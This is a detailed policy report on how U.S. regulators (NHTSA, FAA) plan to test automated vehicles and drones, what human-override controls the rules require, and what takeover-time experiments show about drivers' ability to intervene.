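NHTSA's standard for automatic emergency braking is the closest it has come to testing a vehicle's decisions. The version issued in 2024, with compliance due in September 2029, would require new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph without help from the driver, and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The test uses dummy vehicles and pedestrians in prescribed positions. It shows that a narrow driving task can be tested objectively, but it does not cover choosing a lane, reading a police officer's hand signals or leaving room for an ambulance.

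Much of NHTSA's current work adapts the old equipment tests to cars without drivers. The NHTSA research behind this work found that some standards refer to a driver or depend on a person performing an action during the test, such as pressing a brake pedal, which a driverless car may not have. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the last volume of that research covered 23 standards. It also lists rule changes, including one that would put the tire placard on the left side of a car that has no driver's side.

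NHTSA says each proposal would keep the current level of safety performance. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, gave mirrors as another example of equipment a driverless car does not need, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

### The driving test NHTSA has planned

On March 10, 2026, NHTSA announced that it would start writing performance requirements for automated driving systems. It expects the work to produce one or more binding federal standards. The Office of Management and Budget includes the project in its published list of planned rules as "Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Performance Assessment," RIN 2127-AM99.

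NHTSA intends to identify "behavioral competencies," which are driving tasks a system must be able to perform. It would test them with objective, practicable and repeatable methods, and choose measures to predict and track safety for each competency. The tests would account for how a company plans to use its system and where the system would be the only driver. NHTSA marked the project as deregulatory and cited the differing state laws that companies must now follow.

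NHTSA scheduled an advance notice of proposed rulemaking for October 2026 but does not appear to have published it by early December. On October 23 it proposed new lighting rules, including cyan lamps for vehicles with automated driving systems, as Carter (2026) reported in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*. Pedestrians could see from such a lamp that a computer is driving, but not how well it drives.

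NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) was also an advance notice, in which the agency asked how it could objectively define, assess and manage the safety of automated driving. It did not lead to a federal driving standard. NHTSA is rewriting its voluntary guidance one chapter at a time, with comments open for a year, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*.

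The difficulty is partly legal. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back part of NHTSA's rule on air bags and other automatic crash protection because the agency had not specified the test dummy precisely enough. The court took "objective" to mean that identical tests should give identical results, measured by instruments rather than opinion. Morrison wants a standard under which a manufacturer "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements." The carmakers' Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) likewise argues that self-certification depends on measurable terms, but accepts that methods for assessing automated driving may need to evolve.

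Claims Journal reports that Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. NHTSA could test for this failure by parking a bus on a test track with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, then sending a car toward it at 25 mph. To pass the test, the car would have to stop at a set distance and stay there until the lights went off, which instruments could measure.

But one passed test would be little evidence of how a system handles a bus over the crest of a hill, or one half hidden by a truck. Four kinds of lighting, three road widths, three positions for the bus, three levels of obstruction and two directions of approach already make 216 versions of the test. The number of runs matters too, because a system that stops correctly only 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five in a row.

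A fixed test also encourages companies to train for it. If NHTSA published the exact road and bus, a developer could produce software that handled that scene perfectly and other buses badly. NHTSA could instead publish a range of conditions and choose test runs from it at random. Manufacturers would then have to make their cars work across the whole range, but they would be less sure beforehand of the result. That tradeoff seems worthwhile, though a court might not find such a test objective enough.

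NHTSA's published plan describes tests of what a working system can do, but does not mention blocked cameras, crashed computers or lost connections. NHTSA could add tests of such failures later, using the FAA's list as a model.

Requirements could also come through the United Nations, where the United States voted for a global technical regulation on automated driving on June 24, 2026, alongside China, Japan and European countries. NHTSA had sought comments on a draft covering driving performance, the manufacturer's test environment, the safety case and monitoring after release. The United States is a party to the 1998 agreement behind the regulation, but not to the 1958 agreement. Under the 1998 agreement, a country that votes for a regulation must put the text through its own rulemaking process but does not have to adopt it. The vote therefore gives NHTSA a reason to consider these requirements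 but does not bind American companies.

### Why learned software does not fail like a motor

Engineers first developed failure analysis for parts that break. They estimate how often each part fails, work out what would happen next, and add a backup where the result would be unacceptable. If a sensor and its independent backup each fail once in 10,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only about once in 100 million hours.

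Software does not wear out, and it usually fails by following its design in a situation the designers did not foresee. A second computer running the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment, so the failure rate goes back to one in 10,000, the same as with no backup.

For ordinary aviation software, engineers write down each requirement, trace it to particular lines of code, and check that tests have run those lines. If the requirement is "begin landing when the battery falls to 15%," a reviewer can find the code for it and test it at 16%, 15% and 14%.

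A neural network learns to recognize pedestrians from labeled images, and what it has learned is spread over millions of numbers rather than written in a line of code. A test with a single image can run every part of the network, so checking that all the code has run proves almost nothing. Engineers can't write a complete requirement because nobody can list everything a pedestrian might look like.

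They can test the network on new images, but even a perfect score does not rule out frequent errors. If the network makes no mistakes on 10,000 images, its true error rate could still be three in 10,000. A car that analyzes ten images a second would then make up to about 11 errors an hour. Most might be harmless, since the next image usually corrects them. The dangerous errors are those that last, such as failing to recognize a person in an unusual costume from any angle. The estimate holds only if the test images resemble those the car will analyze on the road.

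Looking for a failed part does not help explain such errors. In 2026, Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal. A car can do this even when its cameras, computers and brakes all work.

Component analysis still works for the parts that do break, including the computers that run the network. Engineers can also use run-time assurance, in which simple, conventional software can override a learned system. For example, a short program might monitor a drone's position and order a landing if the drone crosses a boundary. This works well when the danger is easy to measure, but badly for tasks like recognizing a child, because a monitor able to check that answer would need to be about as complex as the system it was checking.

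The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out the agency's planned approach but creates no requirements. It distinguishes "learned" AI, whose training ends before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing while in use. The FAA can test a learned system and approve that version. An aircraft with a learning system may start to behave differently after the agency tests it, so some checking would have to continue in service.

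The roadmap favors introducing AI in low-risk uses first, then in more critical ones as experience grows. It would require less assurance where a failure would do less harm, so a small cargo drone could use AI before an airliner did. It also advises against describing AI as though it were a person, because the people who design and operate a system remain responsible for what it does.

The durability and reliability criteria already suit learned software better than the older methods do, because the maker has to show how the whole drone behaves, regardless of how the software makes its decisions. If the maker later changes the approved design, including its software, FAA rules on design changes apply. The weakness is that flight tests cover only the conditions in which the drone has flown. A maker can deliberately cause a known failure, such as a lost radio link, but can't plan a test for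 a mistake nobody has anticipated.

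## What the rules say about human control

A maker cannot test for a mistake that nobody has anticipated, so a regulator may also want a person who can step in when one happens. The FAA requires such a person for every flight under Part 107, but NHTSA does not require one for a self-driving car. Both agencies have also proposed rules for machines that nobody could control by hand, the FAA for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight and NHTSA for cars that people will never drive.

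| Operation | Person responsible | What that person can do | Federal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone under Part 107 | remote pilot | direct the drone throughout the flight | in force |
| Type-certified drone | pilot, sometimes of several drones | end the flight or change its route | in force for each certified model |
| Drone under Part 108 | flight coordinator | give commands such as "land" or "return" | proposed |
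| Level 2 car | driver, supervising continuously | steer or brake at any time | no standard for driver monitoring |
| Level 3 car | driver, ready to take over | drive when the car asks, or sooner | no standard for driver monitoring |
| Level 4 robotaxi | nobody in the car | ask the car to stop, if the company offers this | no override required |

### One pilot, one drone

Part 107 puts one person, the remote pilot in command, in charge of each flight and makes that person directly responsible for it. The pilot must be able to direct the drone well enough to keep it within the rules, but the drone can fly itself. A surveyor might program a drone to cross a field in parallel lines without touching the controls, as long as the surveyor could bring it down at once if a helicopter appeared. Someone without a certificate may handle the controls only if the pilot can immediately take over. In an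 emergency, the pilot may break any Part 107 rule as far as the emergency requires.

A pilot may fly only one drone at a time unless the FAA waives this limit. Drone light show companies use such waivers to fly hundreds of drones with one pilot.

The line-of-sight rule also gives the pilot information that does not come from the drone. If a GPS fault makes a drone report that it is hovering when it is drifting toward a road, the pilot can see it move, while someone following the flight only on a map would see a stationary dot. But the rule severely limits how far a drone can fly from its pilot. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* notes that after a disaster, the area that needs inspection may stretch for dozens of miles.

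The pilot of a type-certified drone may be much farther away and may control several drones at once. The FAA's criteria require a way to end or redirect a flight but do not expressly require controls for flying by hand. The drone must also send the pilot the condition of its battery and motors, its position and speed, and the quality of its radio and navigation signals. Without this information, the pilot might not know when a landing was necessary.

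### Flight coordinators under Part 108

The proposed Part 108 would not require a licensed pilot. The operating company would appoint an operations supervisor to manage its flights as a whole and flight coordinators to watch the drones. Pilot Institute, a drone training school, compares the coordinator to a traditional pilot in command without formal certification. The company, not the FAA, would have to make sure its supervisors were qualified.

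Coordinators would control drones through what the FAA calls simplified user interaction. If a child ran under a drone that was lowering a package into a yard, the coordinator could tell the drone to abandon the delivery and return, and the automation would work out the path and motor speeds. The coordinator could not steer the drone two feet to the left with a joystick. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups and many operators told the FAA this design effectively rules out traditional piloting.

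The FAA wrote that it wanted "a predictable and clear pathway for safe, routine, and scalable" drone operations. The goal of scaling up explains much of the proposal's design, which would let one coordinator monitor several drones. If every drone needed its own pilot, a company with 50 drones in the air would need 50 pilots, and delivering a sandwich by drone would rarely be worth the cost.

Under the proposal, a company with a permit, the simpler of two kinds of authorization, could have up to 100 active drones for package delivery, or 25 for surveying or farm work. A company that wanted more would need a full operating certificate. These caps apply to the whole company and do not specify how many drones one coordinator can safely oversee.

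That number depends on how often the drones need help. Suppose each drone needs a coordinator's attention for five minutes once every ten flight hours, and one coordinator oversees 20 drones. While the coordinator deals with one drone, the other 19 will make 19 × 0.1 × (5/60) ≈ 0.16 requests on average. The chance of at least one request is 1 − exp(−0.16), or about 15%. If the coordinator oversees five drones instead, the chance is about 3%.

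This calculation assumes that problems arise independently, but the worst ones often don't. A thunderstorm can affect all 20 drones at once, and the coordinator would then have to rely on each drone to follow its own emergency plan.

### What drivers have to do

SAE defines a Level 2 system as one that a driver must supervise continuously. State traffic law generally makes the driver responsible for the car, but no federal standard requires the car to check whether the driver is paying attention.

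Carmakers therefore choose how to monitor drivers. Some cars measure small forces on the steering wheel, which can show that a hand is on the wheel but not where the driver is looking. Others point an infrared camera at the driver's face and sound an alert if the driver looks away for too long. The camera can detect a driver reading a phone, but not one who is staring at the road and thinking about work.

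In 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems, including how well they monitored the driver and responded to inattention. It rated 11 poor and only one as high as acceptable. NHTSA can treat weak monitoring as a safety defect, as it did before the Tesla Autopilot recall. In 2021 Congress told the Department of Transportation to research driver monitoring and decide whether to write a rule. In the countries that apply it, UN Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, already requires Level 2 systems to monitor the driver's hands and eyes.

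A Level 3 driver must stay awake and in the seat to be ready to take over, but no federal standard requires the car to check that the driver is doing so. The UN regulation under which Germany approved DRIVE PILOT requires the car to confirm that the driver is in the seat, belted and available, and to stop if the driver ignores a request to take over.

At Level 4, nobody in the car has to be ready to take over.

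### Cars without a brake pedal

NHTSA's brake standard for light vehicles dates from 1995 and was written on the assumption that every car has a driver. It requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the agency proposed on June 26, 2026, to drop both requirements for cars without "manually operated driving controls," a term it had defined in 2022 when it revised 13 crash-protection standards. All the existing requirements would still apply to cars that a person can also drive, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*.

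In a car without a brake pedal, onboard systems would have to apply the brakes. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that a manufacturer could not rely on a system that only sent braking signals from outside the car. This is a sensible protection, because a car that lost its phone signal could otherwise lose its brakes too.

The car would still have to stop within the same distance, but NHTSA would measure that distance from the moment the computer sends the braking command. Today's test measures it from the moment someone applies force to the pedal. Neither version counts the time spent recognizing the danger. A car traveling at 62 mph that takes an extra half second to recognize a stopped truck goes another 45 feet before it starts to brake, and it could still pass the test.

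The proposal would require the brake warning light, which now has to be visible to the driver, to be visible from every seat. NHTSA tentatively concluded that passengers need the warning to decide whether and how to use the car. It also asked whether a phone notification might work better than a light.

That decision is easy at the curb, but if the light comes on at 40 mph, the passenger needs a way to stop the car. NHTSA said in a footnote that it was "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to do that or how the car should respond. It plans to address the question through its authority over defects for now, and later through standards for automated driving.

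In 2020, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group linked to SAE, issued a voluntary recommendation that every fleet-operated Level 4 or 5 vehicle without a human driver give passengers an emergency stop function, a call function or both. ANSI (2020) reports that the group wanted passengers to be able to distinguish these functions from ordinary requests, such as a change of route. The consortium's director compared them to the stop and call buttons in an elevator, which people understand even though they do not operate the elevator.

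On the day it proposed the brake change, NHTSA withdrew its 2025 proposal for a voluntary oversight program. The agency expected few companies to join, since industry groups had told it that the reporting burden outweighed the benefits. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, had wanted NHTSA to make the program mandatory. The program would have given NHTSA one way to examine how a car handles passenger requests before it enters service.

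AAMVA, whose members run state motor vehicle agencies and enforce traffic law, cautioned NHTSA against letting manufacturers remove manual brake controls. Its members deal with automated vehicles at roadside stops and in emergencies, where a police officer, rather than a passenger, may need to move or secure the car.

NHTSA extended the comment period on its proposed brake-pedal change by 30 days from the original July 27 deadline. Until a final rule takes effect, a manufacturer that wants to leave out the brake pedal generally needs an exemption. Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* reported in late October that NHTSA was still investigating Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The article wrongly describes the brake-pedal change as already decided.

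### Other controls and the October lighting proposal

No federal standard requires an accelerator pedal, NHTSA confirmed to Commercial Carrier Journal (*DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*). Axios' *Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era* (2026) reported that steering wheels were still required but that this requirement could be dropped next. Some standards have test procedures that depend on a steering wheel. In the electronic stability control test, for example, a machine turns the wheel sharply while the car is moving. NHTSA has said it intends to update that standard and those for mirrors, displays and controls.

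Passengers lose little when some of this equipment is removed. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) proposes that cars without manual driving controls need not display which gear they are in, since passengers who cannot change gear have little use for that information.

Lighting changes that NHTSA proposed in October would apply certain requirements for turn signal, hazard light and headlight controls only to cars with manual driving controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026). This proposal is harder to judge. Passengers don't need to operate the turn signals, but if a robotaxi stops in a dark traffic lane and its computer fails to turn on the hazard lights, a passenger with a switch could warn approaching drivers.

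The cyan lamps in the same proposal would be optional. They could be lit only while the automated system was driving and nobody in the car was expected to watch the road. On a Level 3 car, they could help a police officer distinguish a driver who may look away from one who should be supervising. NHTSA has not estimated their safety benefit and said it lacked enough information to require them.

### Remote assistance and California's rules

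Even a Level 4 robotaxi may need remote assistance. Suppose one stops behind a delivery truck blocking its lane and can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. The car sends its camera images to a remote worker, who confirms that the truck is parked and that the car may go around it. The car then plans its path, checks for oncoming traffic and decides when to move.

In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes over the connection while watching video. With a half-second delay at 25 mph, the car travels 18 feet before it responds to what the driver saw. A lost connection is also more dangerous, because it leaves the car without a driver in the middle of a maneuver, whereas a car waiting for advice can stay where it is.

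No federal rule in force sets training or staffing requirements for the people who assist ordinary robotaxis. NHTSA required Zoox to keep its remote operators in the United States, but only as a condition of its exemption.

California has gone further. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules the state adopted in 2026. They require companies to:

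- provide a two-way communication link and respond to first responders within 30 seconds
- give first responders access to manual override systems
- direct their vehicles to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official order
- meet new standards for remote operations

The standards for remote operations include licensing qualifications and training for remote drivers, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

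The 30-second link is useful when a robotaxi has stopped across the entrance to a fire station, but it is too slow to prevent a collision, since a car going 25 mph covers 1,100 feet in that time. The manual override is a backup if the remote worker cannot fix the problem or the connection fails. A car with no steering wheel or pedals would need another way for a firefighter to move or disable it.

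California has also changed its definition of a test vehicle. The older definition described a vehicle that needed a test driver or remote operator to supervise it continuously. The revised definition describes one that can operate without a person controlling or monitoring it (California DMV, 2026). The state's newer rules put less weight on constant supervision and more on whether a person can reach the vehicle when something goes wrong.

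### Whether manual control is the last safeguard

Pilots and safety advocates have good reason to want manual controls, because a person fails differently from a computer. A pilot who sees a drone heading for a power line does not share the drone's error, whereas a backup computer running the same software would. Manual control can also help with problems nobody planned for, since a menu of commands contains only the responses its designers thought of. For example, an inspector flying close to a bridge might need to back out along an unusual path after a gust of wind disrupts the automation.

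Small drone operators also object to the FAA's plans for Part 107 waivers, which many of them already use to fly beyond their own sight. DLA Piper reports that the FAA's proposal would end new waivers of this kind without giving current holders a clear way to move to Part 108. Industry associations asked the FAA to recognize operators' records of safe flying under waivers. DroneXL (2025) expects Part 108 as proposed to require too much paperwork for the average user to fly under it. A two-person inspection company could therefore lose both its hand-flown drones and its simplest legal way to do long-distance work.

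The case against manual control is strongest when the person is far away or unprepared. A remote pilot has only the drone's own data and cannot fly by hand once the radio link fails. In a robotaxi, the person nearest the pedal may be drunk, asleep or a child. Sidley notes that a passenger could override the driving system by accidentally pressing a brake pedal, and Crowell & Moring add that somebody might do it on purpose. On a freeway with a truck close behind, either could cause a serious crash.

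Manual control can reduce or increase accidents, depending on how reliable the automation is. Suppose a drone's automation makes an error that would cause an accident once every 10,000 flight hours, and a pilot with manual controls corrects half of those errors. Over 100,000 hours, the pilot prevents five accidents. If the pilot also takes over unnecessarily once every 100 hours, and one in 500 of those takeovers causes an accident, manual control causes two accidents over the same period, for a net reduction of three.

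If better automation makes a dangerous error only once every 100,000 hours, the same pilot prevents half an accident on average in that time and causes two. Manual control causes more accidents than it prevents once errors are rarer than about one every 25,000 hours. These figures are invented, and the real ones would differ between a trained inspector and a robotaxi passenger, so a single rule for both would make little sense.

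A regulator can also choose an option between full manual control and none. A passenger who smells smoke only needs to make the car pull over and unlock its doors. The automation could choose where to stop, which avoids most of the danger of a passenger suddenly pressing a brake pedal. NHTSA could require that function in the same rule that removes the pedal. The FAA could likewise let trained crews keep manual controls for work close to structures and leave long delivery flights to the automation.

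## Experiments on whether people can take over in time

A manual control prevents an accident only if somebody uses it in time. "Override" can mean noticing a fault without a warning, answering a request to take over, or pressing stop. In experiments, drivers are best at answering requests, usually within a few seconds, and much worse at noticing faults without a warning. In one set of test-track trials, more than a quarter of drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. Almost anyone can press a stop button, but the driving experiments give little evidence about whether people press it at the right moment or whether the machine then stops safely.

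### How long drivers take to answer a request

Takeover time runs from a request to take over, or from the start of a dangerous event, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The experiments produced 520 average takeover times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a mean of 2.72 seconds. A car at 65 mph travels about 260 feet (79 meters) in 2.72 seconds.

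Individual drivers vary even more. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers either to read a newspaper or to monitor the car while it drove itself at 70 mph in a simulator. With no emergency, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and those who were reading were slower and more variable. At 65 mph, a driver who took 25.7 seconds would travel about 2,450 feet before taking over. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton wants designers to allow for the full range of times, not just the average.

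Drivers with time to spare can put down the newspaper and check the mirrors before taking over, so the slowest time, 25.7 seconds, does not show how long anyone would need in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. In several of the experiments, however, hurried drivers braked or steered dangerously hard.

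The table gives average effects from experiments that compared two conditions directly. The results for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| The driver is holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| The driver's eyes were closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| The driver has already taken over once | 1.00 second faster |
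| The request uses sound, not only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster |

A carmaker cannot decide how much warning to give from the average takeover time alone. Suppose drivers take three seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and their times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 2.1% of takeovers would then take longer than seven seconds, and 0.27% longer than ten. If a fleet issued a million takeover requests a year, about 21,000 would still be unanswered after seven seconds and 2,700 after ten.

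These figures are invented, but very slow responses are a real problem. Zhang and colleagues warned that their results cannot be used to determine how much warning is safe, because accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. The averages also leave out participants who never responded, which makes drivers look faster than they are. A longer warning reduces the number of failures, but the car still needs a way to stop safely when the driver doesn't respond.

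### Taking over without looking at the road

A driver can take control before knowing what is on the road ahead. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024) studied 30 Volvo Cars employees on a public road in Gothenburg, Sweden. The participants thought the car was driving itself, but someone in the back seat was driving it with a second set of controls. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz experiment. Participants could read or use their phones between the four requests to take over. After each request, they had six seconds to take control by holding down two buttons on the steering wheel.

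The participants typically looked at the road 41% of the time while the car seemed to drive itself, compared with 75% when they drove manually. One second after a request to take over, 8% of their gaze was on the road. The request appeared on the display behind the steering wheel, so most looked there first. Their attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to normal. A car going 65 mph would travel 1,430 feet in that time, although the traffic in this experiment was slower.

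Pipkorn (2022) reports in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* that every participant took over within ten seconds, but 5% did so without looking ahead first. Thirty drivers each answered four requests, or about 120 in total. By the zero-failure formula used for crash records, that many successes would rule out only a failure rate above 2.5%. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because the same people answered repeatedly.

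A better warning, such as one that appears closer to the driver's view of the road, might solve part of the problem. Pipkorn also suggested using a camera to prevent drivers from switching off the automation until they have looked ahead. The car would still need to let the driver brake at once in an emergency, in case the camera was wrong.

### Watching an obstacle without avoiding it

A Level 2 driver has to supervise continuously and may get no request to take over before a hazard appears. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested how well people supervise in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), using three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The test car drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes behind another car, mostly at about 43 mph. The car in front then swerved, revealing either a filled garbage bag or an inflatable model of a stationary car. The driver had about three seconds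 to avoid the object.

In the first experiment, the test car braked by itself. Only six of the 30 drivers steered away, and one was asleep. In the other two, the car did not brake for the object, and 21 of 76 drivers (28%, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 39%) hit it while looking at it.

Instructions and reminders did not prevent the crashes. Researchers had told these 76 drivers that they were responsible for supervising the car, and 60 of them had also attended a class about a week earlier on what the car could not handle. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and, for those who had to hold the wheel, their hands on it.

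The drivers who crashed seem to have trusted the car too much. In the second experiment, five of 16 drivers hit the garbage bag. Their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation averaged 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.5 for the drivers who avoided it. The drivers gave these ratings afterward, so some may have been explaining their own failure to act. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021) examined the responses of all 76 drivers in more detail. Only drivers who reported high trust crashed, and requiring hands on the wheel did not make drivers steer earlier. All but one of the 76 drivers looked surprised, which suggests most of those who crashed had noticed the object but did not realize they had to act.

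Some participants said they had assumed a collision in a controlled test would probably be harmless, so the crash rate on a real road could be lower than 28%. The experiments still show that watching the road is not enough if the driver expects the car to deal with whatever appears.

Pipkorn repeated the test with a car that issued a takeover request nine or 18 seconds before it would reach the object. Drivers could do other things until the request, yet none crashed. The request made clear that avoiding the object was now their job.

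The tests also differed in the driver's role. Drivers who received a request to take over had been using a system that was fully responsible for the driving until then, while the others had been supervising throughout. Even so, the contrast is good evidence that people respond to a clear, early request more reliably than they catch a mistake by a car that has seemed nearly perfect.

A car can request a takeover only if it detects a problem; otherwise the driver has to notice the error unaided. Partial automation seems to make that harder. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers responded to hazards later with hands-off Level 2 automation than when driving manually, which left them less time before a collision.

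### Whether reminders keep drivers ready

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with reminders that become more insistent when ignored. In a field study described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, these reminders were very effective at changing drivers' behavior. But drivers also learned how the reminders worked, and the longer they used the system, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after an alert stopped. A 30-minute experiment could easily miss this learning.

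None of the 14 systems that IIHS rated met all its driver-monitoring requirements, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. Ford's systems immediately issued an alert when something covered the camera or the driver's face, but they did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with another task. BMW's system did not react to a covered camera, and the Mercedes-Benz system had no driver-monitoring camera.

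Zhang and colleagues found that vibration and sound each shortened takeover times by 1.41 seconds compared with a purely visual request. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* describes research on lane departure warnings that suggests drivers find vibration less annoying than sound. A system could therefore start with vibration and add sound if the driver does not respond.

Another approach is to let drivers make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. In a survey described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of cars that allow this were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The difference is promising, but the survey didn't measure how drivers respond to a hazard.

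Crash data show how drivers, automation and reminders perform together. IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied BMW and Nissan vehicles with partial automation and found no safety benefit beyond that of crash avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. If drivers reliably corrected the automation's mistakes and the automation prevented many of the drivers' mistakes, these vehicles should have had fewer crashes than those with crash avoidance features alone.

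### What happens after a driver intervenes

Drivers step in without a request, often in ordinary traffic. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems and examined 6,206 in which the driver kept to the lane or followed another car, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at red lights. In 65.6% of takeovers by braking or steering, the driver began before the system switched off.

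Danger often kept increasing after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou measured danger by time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before.

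A shorter time to collision doesn't necessarily mean that the driver responded badly. Suppose a car is 120 feet behind a truck and closing at 30 feet per second, so the time to collision is four seconds. The driver then brakes hard enough to reduce the closing speed by five feet per second every second. The car will stop gaining on the truck with 30 feet to spare, but after the first second the time to collision has dropped to 3.7 seconds:

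(120 − 27.5) / (30 − 5) = 3.7

Wang and Zhou estimated that about three-quarters of these closing conflicts ended, or returned to their earlier level of danger, within five seconds. The recordings therefore show that drivers who intervene usually improve the situation, although not at once. They cannot show how often drivers fail to intervene, because they include only takeovers that happened. Many clips also came from volunteers who use openpilot, an add-on driver assistance system, and who may understand automation better than most drivers.

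The same delay limits a stop button. A car braking at 23 feet per second every second, the rate used earlier for a dry road, needs almost 200 feet to stop from 65 mph. If a remote worker's command takes a second to arrive, the car travels another 95 feet before it begins to brake. A passenger avoids that radio delay but still must recognize the danger in time.

A stop button takes less skill to use than a steering wheel. But participants in driving experiments were licensed drivers sitting behind a wheel, so the results provide little evidence of how well robotaxi passengers would use a stop button or how often they would press it unnecessarily. To find out, researchers would have to test ordinary passengers, including some who were tired or had never ridden in a robotaxi, and record how quickly they pressed the button and where the car stopped.

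### One person supervising several machines

The takeover experiments described here put one person in charge of one car, so the FAA cannot use them to determine how many drones a flight coordinator could safely oversee under Part 108. But they identify delays that any calculation of that number should include.

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines that one person can control. If each machine runs for a time N before it needs help, and helping it takes a time I, a simple upper limit is:

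number of machines = N/I + 1

Suppose a drone flies for ten minutes between problems and each problem takes one minute to solve. One coordinator can then handle at most 10/1 + 1 = 11 drones. If the coordinator first needs 15 seconds to understand what is happening, each problem takes 75 seconds and the limit falls to nine. If the coordinator also sends ten commands and waits 1.5 seconds for the result of each, each problem takes 90 seconds and the limit falls to seven.

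| Work for each problem | Time needed | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 60 seconds | 11 drones |
| Understand it, then solve it | 75 seconds | 9 drones |
| Understand it, then solve it over a delayed connection | 90 seconds | 7 drones |

The 15 seconds is how long drivers in Gothenburg took to return their attention to the road, and a drone coordinator might be faster or slower. The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that the coordinator never rests and that problems arrive one at a time. If a storm affected all seven drones at once, the last would wait nine minutes for help.

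The formula covers only drones that send a request for help. A coordinator who divides attention equally among seven drones can watch each for less than nine seconds a minute, and could easily miss a brief fault that sets off no alarm. Adding drones therefore leaves less time to watch each one for such faults, even when the coordinator can still answer every request.

To set a limit with confidence, researchers would need to test trained coordinators on full shifts with different numbers of drones, workloads and communication delays. The tests should include several simultaneous emergencies and some faults that trigger no alarm, and should record missed faults and unsafe commands as well as response times.

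### How far the results apply to everyday use

Only five of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed used a real car. People may respond less urgently in a simulator because they cannot be hurt. Simulator experiments can still show that people respond faster to one warning than another, even if the exact times differ on the road.

Simulators can also make drivers look worse than they are. On the test track, Pipkorn did not find the severe delays after automated driving that earlier simulator studies had reported. In many of those studies, the request to take over came when the hazard appeared, so drivers had to prepare and respond at once. Pipkorn issued the request several seconds earlier, so the better results may come as much from the earlier request as from the real car.

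Volunteers also expect to be asked to take over. In the experiment for *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), researchers at Delft University of Technology told participants about the system's limits and instructed them to respond promptly. Each person took over nine times, and every request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. Since people are about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first, the experiment mostly measured practiced drivers.

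Participants in newer studies may not represent the public. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) tested 41 people from a local university, with an average age of 23. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on takeover time but recommended testing more drivers over 80.

Researchers often use artificial tasks to control how busy a driver is. In one condition of the experiment for *When Context Dominates* (2026), participants did a memory exercise that required them to keep track of what they had heard two items earlier. This occupies the mind in a repeatable way but leaves the person sitting upright with both hands free, whereas a driver with a laptop and a cup of coffee has to put both somewhere before steering.

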